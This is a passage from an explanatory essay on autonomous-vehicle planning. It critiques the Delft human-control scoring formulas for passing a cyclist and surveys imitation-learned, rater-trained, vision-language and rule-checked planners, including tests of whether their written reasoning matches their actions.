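where $F_i(\tau)$ is person $i$'s average score over the whole trajectory and $w_i$ is that person's weight. The weights add up to 1. The factor $B(w)$ is a balance term, meant to discourage designers from leaving anyone out. Without it, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum.

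The simulation compared three ways of passing the cyclist with staying behind:

| Trajectory | Rank with equal weights | Whose weight favours it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes with a small gap | Highest | Driver |
| Passes with a medium gap | In between | None named |
| Passes with a large gap | In between | Cyclist |
| Stays behind | Lowest | Policymaker |

The closest pass scored highest, and the only lawful option scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could switch the choice from one trajectory to another. Some switching is unavoidable when software picks the best of a few distinct options, because at some point the second-best overtakes the best. The switching matters here because nobody knows the right weights precisely enough to say which trajectory would score highest under them.

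The medium gap was designed to be the balanced option, yet the paper identifies no weights that favour it. Weighted sums often fail to favour compromises, but the paper does not give the individual scores needed to confirm that this is the cause.

### Why the closest pass scores highest

Although the method was built to respect the cyclist's reasons, it favours the pass that leaves the cyclist the least room, because its distance term changes little at close range. At the closest moment of a pass, the term is 0.27 with 1.5 metres of clearance, 0.22 with half a metre, and 0.20 if the car touches the cyclist. The decay is this gentle because it starts at 8 metres, a distance that suits a car following behind but not one passing alongside. Most of the score has already gone by the time the car is close enough for an extra metre to matter to the cyclist.

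Averaging over time shrinks the difference further. Suppose a trajectory lasts ten seconds and the car passes at 30 km/h. Ignoring the lengths of the car and the bicycle, and the term for being followed, the cyclist's average is about 0.89 with either clearance. The extra metre raises it by only 0.006. But if that metre puts the car one metre over the line for three seconds instead of just on it, the policymaker's average falls by about 0.05. With equal weights, the policymaker's loss from giving the cyclist more room is therefore about eight times the cyclist's gain.

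The length of the trajectory also affects the score. The same pass lowers the cyclist's score by about 0.11 if the software averages over ten seconds, and by 0.04 over thirty. A frightening moment counts for less only because the planner includes more uneventful driving after it.

The dissertation notes that designers could combine the moments in some way other than averaging them. Using the worst moment, an obvious choice for safety, would not be enough here because the cyclist would gain 0.05 from the extra metre while the policymaker would lose 0.18. Either the distance term has to become much steeper at passing distance, or a minimum clearance has to apply as a hard constraint.

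### A balance term that cannot change the choice

The balance term is

$$B(w) = \left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i - w_i^*)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i^*)^2}}\right) \cdot \min_i \frac{w_i}{w_i^*}$$

where $w_i^*$ is the ideal weight, here one third for each of the $n = 3$ people. The first factor falls as the weights move away from the ideal. The second is zero if anyone has no weight at all. With equal weights, $B = 1$.

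Suryana and colleagues give a second example, in which the driver has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, and report a balance of 0.487. The printed formula gives 0.40. The square root in the numerator is 0.189 and the one in the denominator is 0.577, so the first factor, one minus their ratio, is 0.673. The second factor is 0.2 divided by one third, or 0.6. Leaving out the division by 0.577 gives the reported 0.487. The dissertation repeats both the formula and the 0.487.

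This slip doesn't affect the results, because the balance term depends only on the weights, not the trajectory. It multiplies all four scores by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. If a designer gave the cyclist 1% of the weight and split the rest equally, $B$ would be about 0.02. All four scores would be tiny, but the software would still pick the trajectory that suits the other two. The only exception is a weight of exactly zero, which makes every trajectory score zero and leaves the software with no basis for a choice.

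Suryana and colleagues suggest that designers may sometimes need to adjust the balance term as well as the weights to get the priorities they intend. As long as the term stays above zero, adjusting it can't change which trajectory is chosen under a given set of weights. A balance term could affect the choice if it used the three people's scores for each trajectory, for example by penalising one that leaves somebody far worse off than the others. An auditor can use the current term to detect lopsided weights, which is useful but falls well short of the dissertation's claim that it "ensures proportional representation".

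### Following from further back

The result for staying behind depends on how closely the car follows. Under the supervisor's limits, a car that stays 13 metres behind the cyclist gets a full score for everyone affected. It is on its own side of the line and more than 8 metres from the cyclist. Because it is also more than 12 metres away, the driver's score stays at 1 however long the journey takes. The supervisor would therefore never intervene, even though the car would need 12 minutes to cover the kilometre.

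If the planner offered this trajectory alongside the other four, it would rank first under any weights that count everyone, because it scores the maximum of 1 for each person. The supervision paper also writes the 0.7 thresholds as hard constraints on the controller. If engineers enforced them, hanging back would be the only option the car could sustain, because passing brings it too close to the cyclist and following closely eventually uses up the driver's time limit.

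The driver wants to avoid a long delay, but the formula measures time spent close to a bicycle. Like the image classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them, it relies on something that only happened to accompany its real target. The two measures matched in the simulation, where the car followed closely, but they stop matching as soon as the gap widens. Counting the time lost compared with driving at the speed limit would fix this particular fault.

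The model also leaves out people whose reasons matter. The experts the Delft group interviewed based much of their case for overtaking on the drivers queueing behind, but the model has no score for those drivers or for oncoming ones. Engineers could add both groups, since the framework can take any number of people, but each would need its own formula and weight.

### How the Delft group answers

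Suryana and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They leave open which weights are ethically right and whether the weights should change with the situation, deferring both questions to future work. They note that police officers may see compliance with the law as all or nothing, whereas the policymaker's formula treats it as a matter of degree. They also note that they tested only one car and one cyclist, without dense traffic or negotiation. The supervision paper adds that a threshold cannot capture how a human driver judges oncoming traffic or visibility in hilly terrain.

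On lawbreaking, they reply that the score "does not endorse such violations" but exposes a tension between the law and other concerns. That is a fair description of a score that an auditor applies afterwards, but it fits less well once the supervisor is connected to a planner, because the car then actually breaks the law.

They also defend the supervisor's simplicity. More sophisticated methods continuously compare several possible courses of action, which takes a lot of computation, whereas the supervisor triggers replanning only when a score is low. Because it works on finished trajectories, engineers can add it to an existing planner, including an end-to-end one, without rebuilding the controller.

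Their best argument concerns transparency. Someone who knows the formulas can work backwards from a car's trajectory to the weights that would justify it. If a fleet regularly passed cyclists with a small gap, a regulator could show, without seeing the company's source code, that this was justified only if the cyclists' interests had little weight. The present formulas would not support that inference, because equal weights also favour the small gap. With a realistic distance term, the method could work well, and it would apply to learned planners as much as to hand-written ones.

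### The 2026 dissertation

Suryana's dissertation, defended in June 2026, brings together the two systems, the expert interviews and several studies of drivers. Like the experts, it puts the safety of vulnerable road users first, but the simulation's main result uses equal weights. Giving the cyclist more weight would move the choice towards the large gap, but somebody would again have to set that weight before the drive.

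Suryana chose the exponential curves for conceptual clarity, and experiments still have to establish their real shape. Suryana writes that the results "do not support direct regulatory deployment", because the thresholds and weights involve moral judgements that institutions would first have to agree on. One of the propositions accompanying the dissertation is that nobody will ever call a system fully under meaningful human control.

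In an analysis of 103 interviews with users of Tesla's driver-assistance software, drivers lost trust when the car departed from their expectations in clearly dangerous situations, but harmless departures often did not bother them. The Delft formulas, which score a plan against people's reasons, do not distinguish dangerous departures from harmless ones. A second of extra waiting reduces a score by 18%, the same as a metre of missing clearance.

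A separate experiment put 24 drivers in a simulator with automation that steered towards a motorcyclist it had failed to detect. In one mode, the driver and the automation could both turn the wheel at the same time. In the other, the automation gave way for a second when the driver pushed hard enough. In the first mode, drivers felt more in control and understood the car better, but felt no more responsible. Most of the measurements the researchers expected to reflect these feelings, such as jerky motion, showed no significant link with them. The participants were aged 23 to 36 and came mostly from a university. The experiment did not use the supervisor or the trajectory score, so it can't validate either.

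The expert questionnaire includes a more direct test, in which experts saw an automated vehicle overtake a cyclist and rated, at seven moments, how far the car took each person's intentions into account, from 0 to 100. Engineers could fit the three curves to ratings like these, preferably from cyclists and other members of the public as well as experts. The ratings would need to cover passes with different clearances to measure how much worse half a metre feels than a metre and a half.

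## Planners that learn their trade-offs

Even if engineers fitted the three Delft curves to people's ratings, they would still have to write the rest of the formula by hand. A neural network can learn the whole trade-off from examples, so nobody has to state how many seconds of delay a metre of clearance is worth. But people still choose the examples, the reward or the instructions, and those choices affect what the car does behind a slow cyclist.

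### Copying recorded drivers

In imitation learning, a network takes a car's camera images from one moment and predicts the car's trajectory for the next few seconds. Training adjusts the network to bring its prediction closer to the path the driver took.

The simplest planners that learn from human driving average the drivers they copy. If half of the drivers steer left around a box in the road and half steer right, the average path goes straight through the box. Newer planners generate several distinct trajectories, but they still have to pick one. Suppose 51% of recorded drivers cross a double line to pass a slow cyclist. A planner that always picks the most common behaviour will cross every time. If engineers remove a few recordings and the share falls to 49%, it will never cross. They could change the policy of a whole fleet without noticing that they had made a decision about it.

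Planners that imitate human drivers also copy their bad habits. A recorded path doesn't show whether a driver crossed the lane line to get around a stopped truck or out of impatience. Engineers can delete the recordings that contain violations, but this also removes the sensible exceptions, and a fixed rule again determines what the network learns.

Difficult scenes are scarce in driving logs. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6.4 million miles of Waymo's logs for rare situations, such as debris on the road or cyclists losing control. Their software flagged about 6,900 miles, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of that, or about 0.03% of all the driving. A network trained to copy ordinary logs therefore has very few hard cases to learn from.

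### Learning from people's ratings

Reinforcement learning trains the planner with a score instead of a recorded path, making high-scoring trajectories more likely. If engineers write the reward by hand, its weights set the trade-off, and the audit of published rewards showed that such weights can be badly wrong. The main alternative is to use ratings from people.

Waymo's dataset has 4,021 of these rare scenes. For each scene reserved for evaluation, trained raters scored three possible five-second trajectories. Each trajectory started with 10 points, and raters deducted 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or poor efficiency.

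These deductions are fixed weights too. Applied literally, they would give 9 points to a car that stays behind the Delft cyclist, because it loses 1 point for slow progress. A car that passes carefully but illegally would get 8, because it loses 2 points for crossing the line. A near miss with the cyclist would bring the same 2-point deduction. Raters may deduct more when a trajectory has several faults, which gives them some discretion.

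The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) then compares a planner's trajectory with the three rated ones. Against a rated path worth $s$ points, the planner gets

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\;0)}$$

where $m$ is the planner's distance from that path divided by a tolerance, taking the sideways or lengthwise error, whichever is relatively larger. The software keeps the best of the three results, averages over the positions 3 and 5 seconds ahead, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

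The tolerance is generous enough that, at a starting speed of 30 km/h, a plan can be 0.86 metres to one side of a rated path after 3 seconds and still get full marks. If raters gave 10 points to passing a cyclist at 1.5 metres, passing at 0.7 metres could also get 10. A plan that hits the cyclist can score 4, the same as a harmless plan that differs from all three rated paths.

A planner can nevertheless learn from very few rated scenes. In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) first trained a vision-language model to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes. They then had the model produce trajectories for 479 rated scenes, eight at a time, and trained it to make the above-average ones more likely. This raised the RFS on hidden test scenes from 7.91 to 7.99, the top result in Waymo's 2025 challenge. On the validation scenes, imitation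 alone had already scored 8.12, compared with 8.13 for the recorded drives.

Scores have risen slowly since then. *DriveMA* (2026) reports 8.079 for its own planner, which uses language, and 8.043 for the best planner without language in its comparison. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, reached 8.135 in October 2026. These differences are small, since a single minor fault lowers the score by a full point.

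The choice of reward seems to matter more. AutoVLA, another vision-language planner, scored only 7.556 after reinforcement learning that rewarded closeness to the recorded path. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to Poutine's use of the raters' scores as its reward, although the two planners also had different training data. Across 19 entries to the challenge, closeness to the recorded path was only mildly related to RFS, so a planner that copies the driver closely does not necessarily satisfy the raters.

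Some methods need only comparisons between trajectories. As *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, training penalises the planner whenever it favours the trajectory a rater rejected over the one the rater preferred. *VL-DPO* (2026) uses a vision-language model in place of the rater. This saves labour, but the planner learns the model's preferences. Human raters aren't neutral either, because their labels depend on their instructions and on how the scenario is framed, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out.

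*Drive My Way* (2026) fits a planner to the habits of individual drivers, 25 of them in its main test. This suits choices that affect only the people in the car, such as how briskly to accelerate, but it is a poor way to decide how closely to pass a cyclist, who has no say in the settings. *StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) scores safety and compliance with road rules the same way for every driving style, but it counts following distance as part of style, even though this distance also affects whoever is in front.

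### The Ethical Decision Head

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) tries to teach a network moral judgement from human feedback. The network is meant to take over only when braking cannot prevent a collision. It then chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right.

One study trained a neural network on hypothetical crash dilemmas. It used 200 dilemmas, each described with 40 numbers, including how many pedestrians stood in each direction. The correct utilitarian answer was to hit the fewest pedestrians, and the study defined the correct Kantian answer as always staying on course. The network reliably learned to stay on course, which shows only that the training software worked.

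For the utilitarian version, two raters from a college population compared pairs of trajectories and said which was more ethical. A model of their preferences supplied 70% of the reward, and a hand-written safety reward supplied the rest. The trained network gave the utilitarian answer in 42.5% of the test cases, whereas accuracy without human feedback peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the network learned this preference faithfully.

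The paper's results are more consistent with overfitting than with a preference for self-sacrifice. Swerving left was the correct answer in half of the 200 dilemmas, but the network trained on human feedback never chose it. A preference for self-sacrifice would not obviously make a car willing to swerve right but never left. The paper also reports that the learned reward had overfitted to noise in the raters' choices, which could easily produce this pattern.

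The 90.3% accuracy is also unimpressive, because the input already contains the pedestrian counts and a one-line program that picked the smallest count would get nearly every case right. The figure can't be a score on the 40 test cases, since 36 correct answers would give 90% and 37 would give 92.5%, so the two accuracy figures come from different measurements.

Mbrice and colleagues accept that two raters cannot show what people in general prefer. Their experiment also has no bearing on everyday driving, because the network cannot brake or accelerate and so could not even follow a cyclist.

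### Planners that reason in words

Some recent planners are vision-language-action models (VLAs) that generate a written explanation before they act. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how one of the best known, NVIDIA's Alpamayo, works. A vision-language model receives camera images, the car's recent motion and a text prompt. It generates a short explanation that links a driving decision to its cause, such as moving left because a stopped truck is blocking the right side. A second network then refines random numbers into a trajectory in a few steps. At each step it can use the first model's internal representation of the images, the prompt and the explanation.

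NVIDIA trained the first version on examples of written reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved the quality of the reasoning by 45%, as judged by another AI model, and its consistency with the car's actions by 37%.

In such planners, the labels on the training examples determine part of the trade-off. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 20,000 difficult clips in which a language model drafts the reasoning and experts correct it. The labels grade alternative actions as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. An action that risks breaking a traffic rule counts as unsafe, while one that needlessly loses progress counts as suboptimal. A model that learns these grades learns to put traffic law above progress, however long the delay. Experts agreed with the drafts for 76% of the alternatives, so many cases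 were hard to grade even with written categories.

The prompt can also contain value judgements. In one prompt, *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) instructs the model to work out what becomes "unsafe, illegal, infeasible, or off-route". Delay is not on the list, so the prompt does little to favour passing the cyclist.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much the guidance matters by having the same language model drive a simulated car on a highway with different values or instructions. Each version drove 200 times in each traffic setting. A run succeeded if the car made 30 decisions without a collision. The efficiency score, out of 10, compares the car's speed with the surrounding traffic's.

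| Guidance | Success, lightest traffic | Efficiency | Success, heaviest traffic | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example cases only | 85.5% | 8.85 | 67.0% | 9.08 |
| Cases with Confucian principles | 93.0% | 8.38 | 72.0% | 8.47 |
| Cases with general safety rules | 88.0% | 8.35 | 44.0% | 8.82 |
| Cases with instructions to drive conservatively | 93.0% | 5.72 | 55.0% | 6.20 |

Instructions to drive conservatively lowered the efficiency score by about a third, and in heavy traffic the car still crashed more often than with the example cases alone. The Confucian principles did best, but their 5-point lead over the example cases alone in heavy traffic could be partly due to chance. Even in light traffic, the best versions crashed in 7% of very short drives, so none of them is safe enough for road use. The experiment still shows that changing the wording can shift the balance between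 safety and speed as much as changing the weights. However, the effect of a weight is easier to predict. It would be hard to guess from the text, for example, that safety rules would do so badly in heavy traffic.

Writing out reasons also takes time. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) identifies the reasoning as the main bottleneck, and *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calls long written reasoning "too slow for real-time driving". When Seo and Joa tested Alpamayo 1.5 in simulation, it produced a new plan every 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 35 metres.

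Planners trained on written reasoning can keep much of its benefit without generating it while driving. Training on written explanations helped Poutine's imitation-trained model, but the model scored 8.12 without generating reasoning and 8.08 with it. Huang and colleagues likewise found that reasoning labels improved planning even with the text output switched off. But without that text, investigators have no explanation to read.

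### Whether the reasons are the real ones

A written reason is useful to an investigator only if it describes why the car acted. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewriting the models' reasoning, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". In Alpamayo 1.5, this moved the trajectory about a fifth as far as blanking out the cameras did. AutoVLA reacted more when the researchers deleted its reasoning than when they changed its meaning.

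They also checked whether each model's trajectory matched the direction given in its reasoning. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. On the second dataset, Alpamayo 1.5's matched in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than a coin toss. This comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo because some of its statements concern small movements within a lane. The test considered only which side the trajectory ended on, which a gentle bend in the road could determine. Still, such an explanation needs further evidence before it can be treated as a record of the decision.

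Seo and Joa handle Alpamayo's reasoning as advice that may be wrong. At each step of refining the trajectory, their software calculates the next change both with and without the reasoning, and combines them:

$$v = v_{\text{without}} + w\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}})$$

With $w = 0$ the reasoning has no effect, and with $w = 1$ the model works as NVIDIA built it. A small learned controller chooses $w$ at every step. In 300 simulated scenes, the car passed 243 without the reasoning, 252 with it and 262 with the controller. At-fault collisions fell from 21 to 13 and then to 7. The car drove each scene only once per setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance. For these tests, Seo and Joa trained the controller to bring plans closer to the recorded drive, so recorded drivers again set the standard.

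Training can also directly target whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it decides. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish this from whether the reasoning improves driving. Their training improved the match between reasoning and decisions by 4% and 18% over two other methods, while driving performance stayed competitive.

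### Learned planners and the 2023 champion

PDM, which won the 2023 challenge on the nuPlan benchmark according to *VLMPlanner* (2025), shows that rules can still be useful. Its rule-based version, PDM-Closed, generates 15 candidate trajectories by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates each one, scores them for safety, progress and comfort, and picks the best.

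*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) compares it with newer planners. In these tests, the simulator moves the car according to the car's own plans, and the other vehicles react. The nuPlan column covers 1,118 mostly ordinary scenes, and interPlan adds 80 harder ones that differ from the training data. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Method | nuPlan | interPlan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
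| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.38 | 24.71 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| GIGAFLOW | Reinforcement learning | 93.8 | not reported |
| FlowDrive* | Imitation with rules added | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| Mosaic | PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* with a shared check | 94.18 | 54.10 |

Three years later, planners trained only by imitation are still behind the rule-based champion. GIGAFLOW, which learned entirely by driving simulated cars among copies of itself and used no recordings from the benchmark, is slightly ahead of it. The hybrids do best on the harder scenes.

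The nuPlan benchmark somewhat favours rule-based planners. *MDG* (2025) lists PDM-Closed among planners with built-in knowledge of how nuPlan scores driving. *nuPlan-R* (2025) notes that the other cars in nuPlan use a simple car-following formula, which PDM-Closed also relies on.

A planner can also score highly without being able to pass the Delft cyclist safely. PDM-Closed's candidate paths stay within 1 metre of the centre of the lane, so on the Delft road the car could cross the line by at most 15 centimetres. If it left a gap of 1.5 metres, the cyclist would have only 35 centimetres of road to ride on. The planner could therefore only stay behind the cyclist or pass too closely.

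### A rule-based check around a learned planner

Learned planners are harder to certify because nobody can read a rule for double lines in a network's weights, so most of the evidence has to come from tests. Even if a planner passed all 300 test scenes, its true failure rate in similar scenes could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Engineers also have to run the tests again after retraining.

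For this reason, many developers put a rule-based check around the learned planner. Mosaic, for example, takes one proposed trajectory from each of two planners, PDM-Closed and FlowDrive*. A verifier predicts the next two seconds, assuming all other road users keep their current velocity, and rejects any proposal that would cause an at-fault collision. A cost function then selects from the remaining proposals. If none remains, the car brakes hard in a straight line.

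The check reduced at-fault collisions from 40 to 16. Each original planner, using its own weaker check, had 25. The researchers judged that faults in the benchmark made 10 of the 16 remaining collisions unavoidable for any planner.

Mosaic's verifier checks only for collisions, so it would let the car cross a double line on an empty road. The cost function accounts for traffic law. It combines time to collision, progress and comfort with fixed weights of 7, 5 and 2, then, like EPDMS, multiplies the result by safety terms. One of these terms falls to zero if the car drives too far against the traffic. Passing the Delft cyclist takes about 24 metres on the wrong side. If that exceeds the designers' limit, the car stays behind the cyclist even if both planners propose a good pass.

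The overall score would hardly show such a problem. When Le Large and colleagues halved and doubled the weights on progress and time to collision, the nuPlan score changed by at most 0.33 points. In the interPlan scenes that require overtaking a parked vehicle, Mosaic scored just 26.85.

If a developer adds a legal check that forbids every crossing of the double line, it blocks the sensible passes of cyclists that the network may have learned. Without a check, the car could also repeat the reckless passes in its training data. To separate sensible passes from reckless ones, the check needs conditions for the cyclist's speed, the view ahead and oncoming traffic, which learning was supposed to make unnecessary. A hard check suits stopped school buses, but for the double line a designer still has to decide how much an illegal crossing matters.

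### Asking a remote worker

A company can also let a remote worker decide whether to make an exception. Waymo and Zoox do this in some situations, and German law permits it. The approach works best when the car can wait, for instance behind a broken-down van.

Asking a remote worker works less well when the answer depends on timing. If the worker takes 30 seconds to respond, an oncoming car travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 400 metres. A worker who saw an empty road could therefore approve overtaking the cyclist in principle, but the car would have to judge the gap itself. Steering the car remotely would not remove the problem, because with a half-second delay, a car at 30 km/h and an oncoming one at 50 km/h get 11 metres closer before a command takes effect.

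The car also has to recognise when it should request help. A system that requests help only when the car is stuck would never do so for the Delft cyclist, and the German procedure has the same gap. More frequent requests require more staff. If each of the 3,871 Waymos in the 2026 construction zone recall requested 30 seconds of help every hour, about 32 workers would be busy on average. Requests also don't arrive evenly, as the San Francisco blackout showed.

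A person in the loop doesn't necessarily make the trade-off either. Before the January violation in Austin, the software prompted the remote assistant only for a fact about the bus, not for a decision on whether the car should pass. For the worker to judge the trade-off, the company would have to request that judgement and show enough of the scene, including any children near the road, which would take longer. If engineers later trained the planner on the workers' answers, the workers' habits would become part of the demonstrations it learned from.
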